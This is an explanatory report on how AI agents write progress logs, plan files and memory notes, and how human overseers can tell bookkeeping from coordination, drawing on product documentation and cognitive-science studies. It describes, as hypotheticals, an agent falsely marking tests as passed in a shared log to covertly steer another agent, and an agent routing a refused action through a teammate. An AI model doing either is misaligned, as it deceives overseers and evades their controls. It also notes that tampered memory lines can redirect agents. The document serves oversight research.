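# Interpreting what AI agents write in scratch files and persistent memory

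## Why agents write notes, and what memory systems ask them to write

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. At each step it might read a file, run a program or search the web, and it uses the result to choose its next action. On long tasks, agents also write a lot of text that isn't part of the product their users asked for, such as to-do lists, progress logs, accounts of what failed and directions for continuing the work. This report calls any such text a note, whether it is in an ordinary file, in a memory directory that the agent's software provides, or in a place where other agents can read it.

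Agents write most notes because they lose their place in long tasks without them. But the same few lines might help an agent resume its own work, set out actions it has yet to take, or tell another agent what to do, and a person reviewing the files later may need to know which purpose they served. To work that out, the reviewer needs some idea of what an ordinary note looks like, which depends heavily on what developers ask agents to write.

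### What an agent loses when its context fills

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the model's output so far and whatever its tools have returned. An agent that opens dozens of source files and runs a test suite after each change can fill the window long before it finishes the task.

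Bigger context windows do not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how all models gradually become less accurate at recalling facts from their context as it grows. Part of the cause is the models' transformer architecture, which lets every token (a word or piece of a word) attend to every other. With n tokens there are n² pairs, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 make ten billion. Another cause is that models are trained on fewer long texts than short ones.

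Developers therefore shorten the context while the agent works. The usual method is compaction, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the run (one agent's work on one assigned task, from start to end) can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version for Claude models in which the service has the model summarize the conversation once the incoming tokens pass a threshold, 150,000 by default. Later requests drop everything before the summary. The default prompt says that the model may not have access to the raw history afterwards, and asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A newer arrangement, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends, lets the developer's application choose when to compact and keep the latest turns word for word.

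In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but leaves out redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter only later.

A context reset is more drastic than compaction because it clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent with a structured handover file. A developer at Anthropic used resets in a system for writing whole applications because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, and compaction alone did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, so the developer dropped the resets. The amount of handover text an agent produces therefore depends partly on the model and the surrounding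 software.

Some software also prompts the agent to write before the text disappears. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts by default when the input reaches 90% of the context window. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that if the agent has a memory tool, most of Inspect's compaction modes first warn it to save key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. They then delete the saved material from the message history, since the files now hold it. Under this design, an agent that writes a burst of notes shortly before the window fills is doing what the developers requested.

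### Chain of thought and notes

Notes differ from chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. Chain of thought stays in the context and in the transcript, which is the record of a run's reasoning, actions and tool outputs. It reaches a later session only if the agent copies it into a file or a summary carries it forward. (A session is one stretch of work that starts with an empty window; a run may take several.)

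Old reasoning is also among the first things removed when the context runs short of space. One of Inspect's modes clears reasoning from earlier turns before it clears any tool results, and by default it keeps reasoning only from the most recent turn. Anthropic's *Context editing* offers developers a similar option. An agent can therefore see a note without the reasoning that led to it. An overseer can sometimes see more because, as UK AISI points out, Inspect trims only what the model sees and keeps the full history.

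Other designs give the overseer less to read. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning into the next context window, and the company's documentation describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. If an agent uses this service, the files it writes may be the only part of what it carries forward that a person can read.

Reasoning and notes overlap a little in practice. In the standard instruction for its memory tool, Anthropic asks the model to record "thoughts" along with status and progress, so a memory file can contain passages that read like chain of thought. These passages still count as notes because the agent chose to store them and a later reader will act on them.

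### One long task, from start to restart

Anthropic's tutorial *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes how its author had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver from scratch. Such a solver predicts what the afterglow of the Big Bang should look like for given cosmological parameters. The work took a few days, with several restarts, and the result agreed with CLASS, an established solver, to within one percent.

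The method begins with a brief, which the user drafts with the agent's help and saves as CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code automatically keeps in its context. The brief describes the deliverables and includes instructions for keeping notes. The agent must continuously update a progress file, CHANGELOG.md, and must read the current status and next steps in that file at the start of every session, before it writes any code.

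Suppose the agent then tries a numerical method, Tsit5, on one group of equations, and it fails because the equations are too stiff, meaning they mix very fast and very slow changes. The agent switches to another method, Kvaerno5, and records the failure and the switch in CHANGELOG.md. This entry is the tutorial's own sample. The file also lists finished tasks, known limitations and accuracy figures at key checkpoints. After each meaningful piece of work, the agent saves its code to Git, a version-control system, so the user can inspect the history from elsewhere.

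The session may end because the context window fills or the computing allocation runs out (the tutorial's sample job requests 48 hours). What the agent learned about the stiff equations is then no longer in its context. When a new session starts with an empty window, CLAUDE.md loads and the agent follows its instruction to read CHANGELOG.md. It finds the status, the accuracy figures and the line about Tsit5, then picks up the next task on the list. Without the Tsit5 line, it might well try that method again, which is why Anthropic ranks failed approaches as the most important entries.

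It is unclear how much the progress file contributed to the project's success, since nobody ran the same project without it. The nearest thing to a measurement is an internal test that Anthropic reported in 2025 when it launched its memory tool. On a set of multi-step search tasks, clearing old material from the context improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. The difference suggests that stored notes helped, but the results come from Anthropic's announcement of its own product, and the test used search tasks rather than coding.

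### Where a note can go

For an overseer the two facts about a storage place that matter most are how long its contents last and who can read them.

A scratch file is a working file that an agent writes during a task and that usually disappears afterwards. OpenSearch's *Scratchpad tools*, part of the documentation for an open-source search engine, describes a strict version. Each time someone starts the agent, the software creates a scratchpad that is empty except for any notes the developer has preset. The agent can read and write it throughout, and the software clears everything but the preset notes when the agent finishes. Yet the documentation's sample instructions call the scratchpad "persistent" and tell the agent to check it for information already saved, before adding further down that the memory is temporary. An agent can get its idea of who will read its notes, and when, from confusing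 instructions like these.

Persistent memory is stored text that later sessions or runs can read. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that it can view, create, edit, rename and delete, and the files persist between conversations. The developer's application stores them and carries out each operation. Claude Code has a separate feature, auto memory, in which the agent keeps notes on each project in a folder on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file, whichever is less, at the start of every session. It doesn't load other files in the folder until the agent opens them.

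A shared store is any place that more than one agent can write to and read from, whether or not anyone intended it for messages. Some shared stores are built for that purpose. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that when Claude Code runs several agents as a team, each has a mailbox file and they share a task list. Agents can also create a shared store themselves, as OpenAI's agents did with a message board in 2026.

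A memory folder can go from private to shared without any change in its contents. Programmers often keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees in Git, and run a separate agent in each. Claude Code gives all the worktrees of a project a single auto memory folder, so a line that one agent saves for its own next session can reach an agent that starts later in another worktree. Sharing is even less predictable with the memory tool, because the developer's application controls which conversations use which store. A reader can't tell from a memory file how many agents have access to it.

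How long files last can vary just as much within one system. When a session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's configuration directory, including the mailboxes, but keeps the task list so that a resumed session can continue. Someone investigating the next day may be able to see which agent had which task, but may have to look in the session transcripts for what the agents told one another.

### What particular designs request

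Memory systems of this sort go back to research projects in 2023. In Generative Agents, a language model played the inhabitants of a small simulated town. The system kept a running record of each character's experiences, and the model used it to write broader conclusions and daily plans. Reflexion had an agent write a short critique of a failed attempt and read it before trying again. MemGPT had the model call functions to move text between its context window and outside storage, an idea borrowed from the way operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. The notes existed because the designers asked for them, and their main reader was the same agent or character at a later time.

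Current products keep that pattern and add other readers. Two designs not yet mentioned belong to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes plan files that the agent revises as it works, and *Memories* describes notes that the software distils from earlier conversations. The table lists the notes each design calls for. These requirements are good evidence of what a developer considers normal, but weaker evidence of what agents actually write.

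| Design | What goes in | When | At whose request | Who reads it back | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude memory tool | Status, progress, thoughts | As work proceeds | The service, by an automatic instruction | Later conversations with the same store | Anthropic |
| Progress file | Status, finished tasks, failures, accuracy figures | Continuously | The user, in CLAUDE.md | The next session; the user | Anthropic |
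| Codex plan file | Approach, progress, decisions | Before and during the work | The user, in AGENTS.md | The agent as it works or resumes; the user | OpenAI |
| CLAUDE.md | Rules and project facts | When a person sees the need | The user or an organisation | Every session in its scope | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto memory | Build commands, debugging insights, preferences | When the agent judges a fact useful later | The software, by default | Every session on that project and machine | Anthropic |
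| Codex memories | Preferences, workflows, known pitfalls | In the background, from earlier conversations | The user, by a setting | Later conversations | OpenAI |
| Agent team files | Tasks, task status, messages | During teamwork | The user, by a setting; then the lead agent | Other agents on the team | Anthropic |

Whenever a developer switches on the memory tool, the service adds unusually forceful instructions to the system prompt. The model is ordered, in capitals, to view its memory directory before doing anything else, and then told "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". An agent that opens its notes at once and writes to them often is following these instructions. Its behaviour is not evidence of concern about being shut down, though it could look that way to someone who hadn't seen the system prompt.

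For software projects, Anthropic recommends a fuller routine. The first session only sets up a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any startup script. Each later session reads these, works on one feature, and records what it completed and what remains before closing. It may mark a feature complete only after testing it end to end. The routine follows a method that Anthropic's engineers published in a November 2025 post. VentureBeat quoted the post's description of the basic difficulty, which is that each new session begins "with no memory of what came before". According to a talk page from the AI Engineer conference (2026), the first agent in that method left a progress file, a Git repository, a startup script, and a feature list with flags for whether each feature passed its tests.

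Codex plan files are closer to manuals. The reader of a plan has only the plan and the project's current files, so the writer must state every assumption. Vaughan (2026), in *The ExecPlan Pattern*, treats this as the main difference from ordinary planning documents. Under one set of rules for these plans, published on Morph's site, the writer must define every term, write for a beginner, and update the sections on progress, surprises and decisions at every stopping point. An agent carrying out the plan should go straight to the next milestone without asking for next steps. OpenAI presents the files partly as an aid to oversight, since a user can check the approach before a long task begins, and reports that a very similar file let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. In a project with these rules, it is normal for a note to be long and didactic, to assume the reader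 knows nothing about the project, and to tell that reader to continue without asking.

People write project instruction files for agents to read. The main example is Anthropic's CLAUDE.md. Codex uses AGENTS.md for the same purpose, and OpenAI's *Customization* describes that file as persistent instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep these files separate from what the agent records for itself. OpenAI advises users to put rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documents and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

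The file a note appears in doesn't prove who wrote it. Claude may have written some or all of CLAUDE.md, since a user can ask it to add a line or run a command that has it generate the whole file from its reading of the project. Notes in a memory folder may come from a separate process instead of the working agent. Codex builds its memories in the background from past conversations, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores and curates the memories. An overseer may therefore be reading an edited version of a note from weeks before, without the circumstances that explained it.

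Other systems explicitly instruct agents to write notes to each other. In Anthropic's application-building system, one agent expanded a short request into a specification, a second wrote the program and a third tested it. Before each stage, the builder and the tester negotiated a contract on what would count as done. One agent wrote a file, and the other replied in it or in a new one. The contract for a single stage had 27 criteria. In Claude Code's teams, the lead agent creates tasks, and the others claim them and mark them complete. Users have to turn this feature on, but Claude can then form a team during ordinary delegation, even if the user never asked for one. The project may then contain mailboxes full of instructions from one agent to another.

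### Three readings, and the question of permission

These designs ask agents for three kinds of writing, often in the same file. Bookkeeping lets a task continue after the agent loses its context, planning sets out actions the agent has yet to take, and coordination is meant to change what another agent does.

A few notes fit a single category. The line about Tsit5 is bookkeeping, and a mailbox message asking a teammate to review a file is coordination. Most notes fit more than one. "Next: port the second module, then rerun the accuracy tests" helps a task continue and also plans future actions. On a shared task list, the same sentence assigns work to whichever agent claims it. The contract between the builder and the tester is a plan written solely to settle what the two agents will do. A Codex plan file that follows its rules can serve as a log, a plan and a set of instructions for a different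 agent, and its author may not have had one main use in mind.

A note's purpose doesn't determine whether it is sanctioned, that is, allowed by the people responsible for the agent. Coordination can be proper, as the mailboxes are, while bookkeeping can break rules. A developer can tell Claude to store only information about a given topic, and Anthropic advises developers who want stronger protection to strip out sensitive data before their software saves a memory file. An agent that noted down a customer's card number to finish a refund the next day would be doing bookkeeping without any scheme, but it would still be storing something it should not. Plans can also be sanctioned, such as one to fix the assigned bug, or unsanctioned, such as one to get into a server outside the assignment.

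An agent that is allowed to use a channel may still be forbidden to send some messages through it. Claude Code lets teammates write to one another freely, but its rules forbid an agent to get around a refusal by passing the action to a teammate. Such a request would be unsanctioned coordination, even though the mailbox itself is allowed. Agents also cannot give consent on the user's behalf. The software tells the recipient that a message came from another Claude session and not from the user, and in one permission mode a separate classifier also reviews each message before delivery.

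A log can also show an approved plan that no person or other agent has read. If the lead agent is in planning mode when it creates a teammate, the teammate may only read files until its plan is approved. But Anthropic states that the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. Auto memory raises a similar but milder doubt, because it is on by default and a user may have allowed months of notes without opening one.

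### A reader with no memory of writing the note

After compaction or a reset, the agent that reads a note doesn't remember writing it. The run is the same because the assignment is the same, but otherwise the agent is in the same position as a different agent that finds the file, with the text, the project's files and its standing instructions to go on. A considerate writer would therefore do much the same for both, giving full file paths, explaining decisions, listing what to do next and warning against what has already failed. The Anthropic developer who compared compaction with resets described the same agent continuing after compaction and a fresh agent starting after a reset, but the text passed on serves the same purpose in both cases.

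In an invented example, an agent writes three notes in a file: the login tests fail for an unrelated reason and should be ignored; the database settings are in a certain location; and the reader should start with the billing module and add a line to the file when finished. The agent could be writing for itself because it is about to lose its context, or for another agent that is sharing the work. The commands are little help in telling which, since handover notes normally consist of commands, and the added line could be for a progress log or a signal to the other agent. If the file is in a memory folder that two worktrees share, it has both kinds of reader, and the notes will influence whichever one opens it, whatever the writer intended. Because the wording doesn't show which reader the agent had in mind, an overseer has to look for [tests outside the text](#) in the surrounding record.

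## What studies of people say about notes to oneself and notes to others

Researchers in several fields have studied how people write notes to themselves and to each other. Some of this work explains why people write things down or move things around when doing so doesn't advance the task. Other studies compare what people write for themselves with what they write for another reader, and an overseer would like to make a similar comparison with an agent's files. But unlike an agent that has lost its context, people who reread an old note usually remember at least a little about writing it.

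### Acting on the world in order to think

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, define an epistemic action as a physical action whose main function is to make thinking easier, such as leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder. It may reduce how much a person has to remember, how many mental steps they have to take, or how likely they are to make a mistake. A pragmatic action is one whose main function is to bring the person closer to a physical goal.

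They looked for epistemic actions in Tetris, a video game in which shapes fall one at a time while the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill rows. Players have little time, so one would expect them to waste no moves. Each move brings a piece nearer to its final position or takes it farther away, so apparently wasted moves are easy to spot.

On the simplest account of the game, the player identifies the piece, chooses a place for it, works out the keystrokes and only then presses them. If so, players should turn an L-shaped piece 1.5 times on average, because it arrives in one of four orientations at random and needs zero, one, two or three turns to reach the chosen one. Players turned it, and other kinds of piece, more often than expected. They also started turning very early, occasionally within 100 milliseconds, before the whole piece had come into view. Kirsh and Maglio thought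 it unlikely that players were acting on a first guess and correcting it later, because a piece that has gone past its target needs up to three more turns to get back, and even experts regularly made the extra turns.

Their explanation is that turning a piece on the screen is a quick way to find out where it fits. A quarter turn by keystroke takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus perhaps 200 to select the key. Imagining the same turn takes an estimated 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. That estimate is rough because it rests on pilot data from three players, but the gap is large. Turning a piece as it enters the screen also exposes its hidden parts 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to do this when neither the visible part nor its column identified the piece, which is when an early look helps most. They didn't know they were using the column, and none of those interviewed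 had noticed that pieces start in different places.

The clearest evidence comes from a rarer habit. In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the piece to the side wall and back. This lets the player check the column by counting squares from the wall, but it can't be a step towards placing the piece, because it moves the piece away from the intended column. Players did this mostly before long drops, when the column is hardest to judge. Intermediate players dropped pieces from about 13 squares up on average, but from about 19 after doing this.

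Kirsh and Maglio warn that one action can serve both purposes, since turning a piece the way it needs to go may also help the player recognise it. They could separate the two functions because they had the timing of every keystroke and could see when the extra moves happened. An overseer could look for similar patterns in an agent's notes, since a single line in a progress file may show nothing about its function. If an agent writes more as its context window fills, whether or not other agents are around, that pattern fits bookkeeping better than coordination.

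Writing that looks unnecessary isn't a sign of incompetence. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that as people learning Tetris improved, they undid a larger share of their moves, even though they played faster. An agent that lists the possible causes of a bug, crosses most of them out and then deletes the list may be working well.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

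An extra turn in Tetris helps only the player who makes it, and only for a moment. Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, describes a memory that lasts about half an hour and has two readers. His stylised account draws on an airline's operations manual, his experience as a pilot and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit.

An airliner slows down to land, and at low speeds its wings can't hold it up unless the crew enlarges them by extending the flaps and slats. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. In a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the pilot who isn't flying reads the weight from a display and finds the matching page in a booklet of cards. At 122,000 pounds, the card lists a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot props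 the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of an airspeed dial. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have relatively little else to do.

Later, when the pilots are busy, neither has to recall a number. The pilot who is flying sees the needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting. Hutchins objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because they don't improve the pilots' own memories but reduce how much the pilots have to remember. In his view, the remembering is a property of the whole system of pilots, cards, dials and speech. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition. They ask the same questions about a group of people and their equipment that psychologists ask about one person's mind, such as where information is stored and how it changes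 form.

The card is a note both to the pilot who put it there and to the other pilot, since both will look at it later. Many of the files that agents write are also for both the writer and others, including those in a memory folder that several worktrees share.

The cockpit also guards against errors by keeping the speeds in several places, which agents' notes often don't do. The speeds are on the card and on two dials, and both pilots have heard them. The card also shows the weight it applies to, so either pilot can check it against the weight display a few inches above. Before landing, each pilot checks the bugs against the card and the other pilot's dial. A wrong entry in one place won't match the others. An agent that resumes from a single progress file can get a similar check only by comparing the file with something else, such as the code.

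### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further than Hutchins and argue that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto, because his notebook entry explains his walk just as Inga's memory explains hers.

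Not every written fact counts as a belief on this view. Otto's entry has four features that make it a good candidate:

1. He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

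Clark and Chalmers say that the first three features certainly matter and that the fourth is arguable. An agent that must read its progress file at the start of every session has something like the first two. Experiments are needed to find out whether it automatically accepts what it reads. The fourth feature matters when someone else has altered the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that a tamperer had put there, and leave the question open. He would believe it unless the fourth feature is necessary, but he would walk to the wrong street either way.

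In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make the main objection, that connecting something to a mind doesn't make it part of the mind. They call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to it but aren't part of it. They also argue that a process counts as thinking only if it involves content that doesn't get its meaning from anything else. A thought about a dog has this kind of content, while the word "dog" on a page means what it does only because people use it that way. Finally, they point to evidence that brains process information differently from any device people use with them.

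Different researchers named Adams take opposite sides in this dispute. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the central argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they think the objection raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a person and a tool. They answer that it does so only if the combined system, as a whole, takes responsibility for what it means.

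An overseer doesn't need to settle this, because everyone involved accepts that the notebook guides what Otto does. Deciding that an agent's file is part of its memory wouldn't help much either. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person, such as a spouse or the waiter at a favourite restaurant, could do the notebook's job if there were enough trust and access, so an agent could rely on a file as Otto does even if another agent wrote half of it. Written words also get their meaning from public convention, as Adams and Aizawa stress. Any agent that can open the file can therefore read a note in plain English, whoever its author had in mind, whereas nobody can read Inga's memory that way.

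### Traces, cues and messages

Some animals coordinate their work without telling each other anything. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation for how termites rebuild a damaged nest, although they seem to pay little attention to each other. A termite adds to the mud it finds, and the new arrangement prompts the next action. Grassé called this stigmergy. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) defines it as work that leaves a trace in the environment and so stimulates further work "by the same or other agents".

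The same agent can be enough. In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe Smith's 1978 experiments on a wasp that nests alone. The wasp digs a narrow hole, lines it with mud and builds a mud funnel over the entrance in five stages. Each finished stage prompts the next. Just after the third stage, Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel, matching the opening that normally starts the sequence. After examining the damage several times, the wasp built a second funnel over the new hole, on top of the first.

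The wasp was following traces of its own earlier work, and termites follow each other's traces by the same mechanism. Agents can do both with a single file. An agent that writes "accuracy tests still failing in module two" on a shared list may only be recording where it stopped, but another agent may read the line and fix module two without being asked. So when several agents divide work smoothly through a shared file, an overseer can't conclude from the result that they were sending each other messages.

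Biologists call this the difference between signals and cues. *Animal Signals* (2003), by John Maynard Smith and David Harper, defines a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. A cue is something that other animals can use but that doesn't exist for that purpose. A tiger that scratches high on a tree trunk signals its size to other tigers. An injured deer's limp, which doesn't benefit the deer, is a cue to a wolf.

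The definition needs adapting for agents, since one agent's notes to another didn't evolve. A reasonable version would require that the agent wrote the line because of what readers would do, or that its training or instructions led it to write such lines because of their effect on readers. If the first agent wrote differently when it had a reader, or stopped writing when nobody read its notes, that would be better evidence than a second agent reading the note and acting on it. The second agent's response isn't enough, because a wolf also responds to a limp in its prey, and the prey doesn't limp in order to affect the wolf.

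A cue can also turn into a signal. Biologists expect either the sender's habit or the receiver's response to come first, because the two are unlikely to appear at the same time. If agents find each other's progress logs useful, they may start to write those logs with other readers in mind. The same file could then contain cues in its early entries and signals in later ones.

The philosopher Paul Grice drew a related distinction that depends on intention. Spots mean measles in the sense that they are evidence of it, so if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean, in another sense, that the bus is full, and they still mean that if the conductor has made a mistake.

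Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, asks what it takes to mean something in the way the conductor does. Wanting to give someone a belief isn't enough. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief near a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he isn't telling the detective anything. Grice also compares two ways of informing Mr X that another man has been too familiar with Mrs X. A photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but a drawing would persuade him only if he realised that whoever drew it was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. According to Grice, to mean something by an act is to intend it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

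Agents can coordinate in either way. An agent that writes "please skip the login tests" to a teammate is telling it something in Grice's sense, since the teammate complies because it recognises a request. Another agent might falsely mark the login tests as "passed" in a shared log so that the next agent won't run them. This agent also intends to change what another agent does, but it succeeds only if the reader doesn't recognise that intention. An overseer who searches the files for messages will find the request but miss the false status.

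Handover notes are also a way of telling someone something. When an agent reads a warning about a failed method after a reset, it heeds the warning because it takes it as something written for a reader, even though the writer was an earlier session of the same run.

Grice also considers how to find out what a person intended. He thinks an explicit plan made beforehand is strong but not conclusive evidence, because a speaker may announce that they will use a familiar expression in an unfamiliar way and then slip back into the familiar one. Similarly, a line in an agent's chain of thought such as "leave this for the other agent" is strong evidence about the note that follows, but the agent may go on to write something else.

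### What people store and whether they check it

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using the body or the environment to reduce the mental work a task demands. In their review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert proposed that people decide whether to offload partly by judging how well they would manage without help. These judgments can be wrong, so people write down some things they would have remembered and don't write down others that they then forget.

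Gilbert's *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (2015) reports four online experiments on reminders, with 1,196 participants. Participants had to drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but also remember to drag a few particular circles to a different side when they reached them. They could set a reminder by moving one of those circles towards the correct side at the start, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door. Reminders improved performance, and people set more of them when they had more to remember or were more likely to be distracted.

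An agent with a long task and a small context window is in the situation where people set the most reminders, so one would expect a person in its place to write notes often. The comparison is limited because Gilbert's participants could choose whether to rely on memory, while many agents write notes because they are instructed to.

In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone showed that saving one computer file can help people learn the contents of another. Participants studied a file, then either saved it or didn't before studying a second. Across three experiments, they remembered the second file better if they had saved the first. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second. Agents can get a cruder version of this benefit when their software deletes saved material from the context window,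 whereas a person who saves a file still remembers some of it.

That remaining memory is a poor defence against tampering. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko and colleagues (2019) let people store lists of items externally and consult them at recall. On one trial, the experimenters secretly added an item to the stored list. People rarely noticed and tended to accept the item as their own. They behaved as Otto would with a false address, although they had normal memories and had worked with the genuine list themselves.

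### Wording for oneself and for another reader

Robert Krauss and colleagues published the basic experiment on audience in 1968, in *"Inner speech" and "external speech"*. They asked people to name a set of colours. Some participants expected to use the names themselves later to pick out the colours, and others expected someone else to use them. People did best with names they had invented for their own use, less well with names another person had written for someone else, and worst with names another person had written privately. An overseer who opens an agent's memory folder may well be in this last position.

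Susan Fussell and Krauss ran a similar study with abstract drawings that have no obvious names, in *The effects of intended audience on message production and comprehension* (1989). People wrote longer descriptions for another reader than for themselves, and described the lines and shapes more literally. They were more likely to use a personal comparison when writing for themselves. In an invented example, someone might write "uncle's hat" for private use and "wide flat oval with a half circle on top" for a stranger. Readers again found the right drawing most often from their own descriptions, less often from those others had written for a reader, and least often from those others had written for themselves.

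The private version of a note can suit its writer's memory well, even if it would not help anyone else. In the five experiments of *Cue generation* (2015), Jonathan Tullis and Aaron Benjamin studied how people write memory cues, which are words meant to bring another word to mind. People who wrote cues to help their own memory made them more distinctive than plain descriptions of the same words, and recalled more with them. They made the cues more distinctive still when they knew that the list contained words they might confuse. The name of a childhood pet may be an excellent cue for "dog" because it points to nothing else, but only for someone who knew the pet.

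In the three experiments of *Cueing others' memories* (2015), Tullis and Benjamin had people write memory cues either for themselves or for others. Those writing for others took longer, left out personal memories, and chose words that people in general associate more strongly with the target, although such words also tend to suggest more alternatives. Other people recalled more from these cues than from cues the writers had made for themselves.

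If an agent's notes followed the same pattern, their wording would suggest to an overseer whom they were written for. Notes to itself would be shorter and full of private references, while notes to others would spell things out and rely on what most readers know. The overseer could also test a note by giving it to a stranger. If the stranger could follow it about as well as its author, the author probably had an outside reader in mind.

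Even for people, this is only a tendency. The experiments used colours, drawings and single words, which are very different from a page of instructions for finishing a piece of software. They also compare averages, so individual notes may not fit the pattern. A careful person who expects to forget may write a longer note to themselves than a hurried person writes to a colleague, and a note to a close colleague may need very few words.

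### Whether agents follow the same pattern

People can keep notes to themselves brief because they remember what was happening when they wrote them. A note like "same fix as above" also works for an agent whose context is intact. After a reset, the agent is in much the same position as Krauss's participants when they had to work from names that other people had chosen for their own use.

A careful agent would therefore write to its later self the way people write to strangers. Explicit wording in a person's notebook would suggest that the notes were meant for someone else to read too, but it is poor evidence of that in an agent's notes.

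Agents aren't necessarily that careful. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many terse personal notes, and an agent with a full context window may find it hard to tell what a reader without that context will need. A note that mentions "the earlier problem" without naming it helps only a reader who can still see the problem, such as the agent itself or another agent with the same transcript. The agent might have written the note to help it think for the next few minutes, much as a Tetris player turns a piece to look at it, or it might have been trying to write a handover note and done it badly.

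Terse wording is no more reliable as a sign that a note is private. Friends can understand each other's hints because they have a lot in common, and two copies of one model have much more in common than any two friends. The copies had the same training, so they probably associate very similar things with a given word or abbreviation. A cue that is too odd for a human stranger might be obvious to a copy, which could easily have come up with it too. Brief messages did work between agents on the message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026.

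However, copies don't share what each has seen in its own run. Their common training should help them understand each other's abbreviations and layout and guess the likely next step, but one copy can't use it to work out what "same fix as above" referred to in another's context. The overseer can therefore learn more by asking what a reader would need to know than by counting words. A later session or another copy could use a note that requires only general knowledge and the project's files, but not one that depends on an unrecorded event in a single run.

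The human overseer may therefore be the reader who understands an agent's notes least, because shorthand that is clear to the agent and to every copy of the model can baffle a person. That person's confusion isn't evidence that the agent was hiding anything, just as Krauss's participants weren't hiding their colours from strangers.

Krauss's design would be easy to repeat with agents. Researchers could tell a model that its notes are for itself after a reset, for a copy, for a different model or for a person, and have each kind of reader try to continue the task from each kind of note. If the model wrote the same way for a copy as for itself, overseers could not tell bookkeeping from coordination by wording alone. If it wrote differently, they would have a baseline for judging that model's other notes, though perhaps only those written under similar instructions.

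The finding about inserted items probably applies to agents more directly than the findings about wording. Risko's participants had handled the original list and still rarely noticed the addition. After a reset, an agent can catch a false line only if the line conflicts with something else it can check, such as the code, the version history or its instructions. Experimenters have altered agents' notes to find out how often the agents notice.

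## Experiments that alter an agent's notes

An experimenter can test how a note affects an agent's behavior by returning the agent to a point before it read the note, changing the note and letting the agent continue. If the behavior differs over many repetitions, the change to the note affected it. Most experiments of this kind date from 2026, and their results vary widely. Agents ignore much of their stored summaries, but a single line in a memory file can lead them to do things they almost never do otherwise.

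### Rerunning an agent from the same point

The experimenter needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's context, its files and the state of its tools. They then run the agent from that checkpoint several times with the note intact and several times with it changed. Deleting the note shows whether it matters. Swapping it for an unrelated note of the same length and layout shows whether the agent was responding to the content or just to the presence of text. Editing one line can show which part of the note matters.

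One rerun of each kind isn't enough, because language models choose their words partly at random and an agent can act differently from the same checkpoint. The experimenter therefore compares how often some chosen action occurs:

effect = P(action given the note) − P(action without the note)

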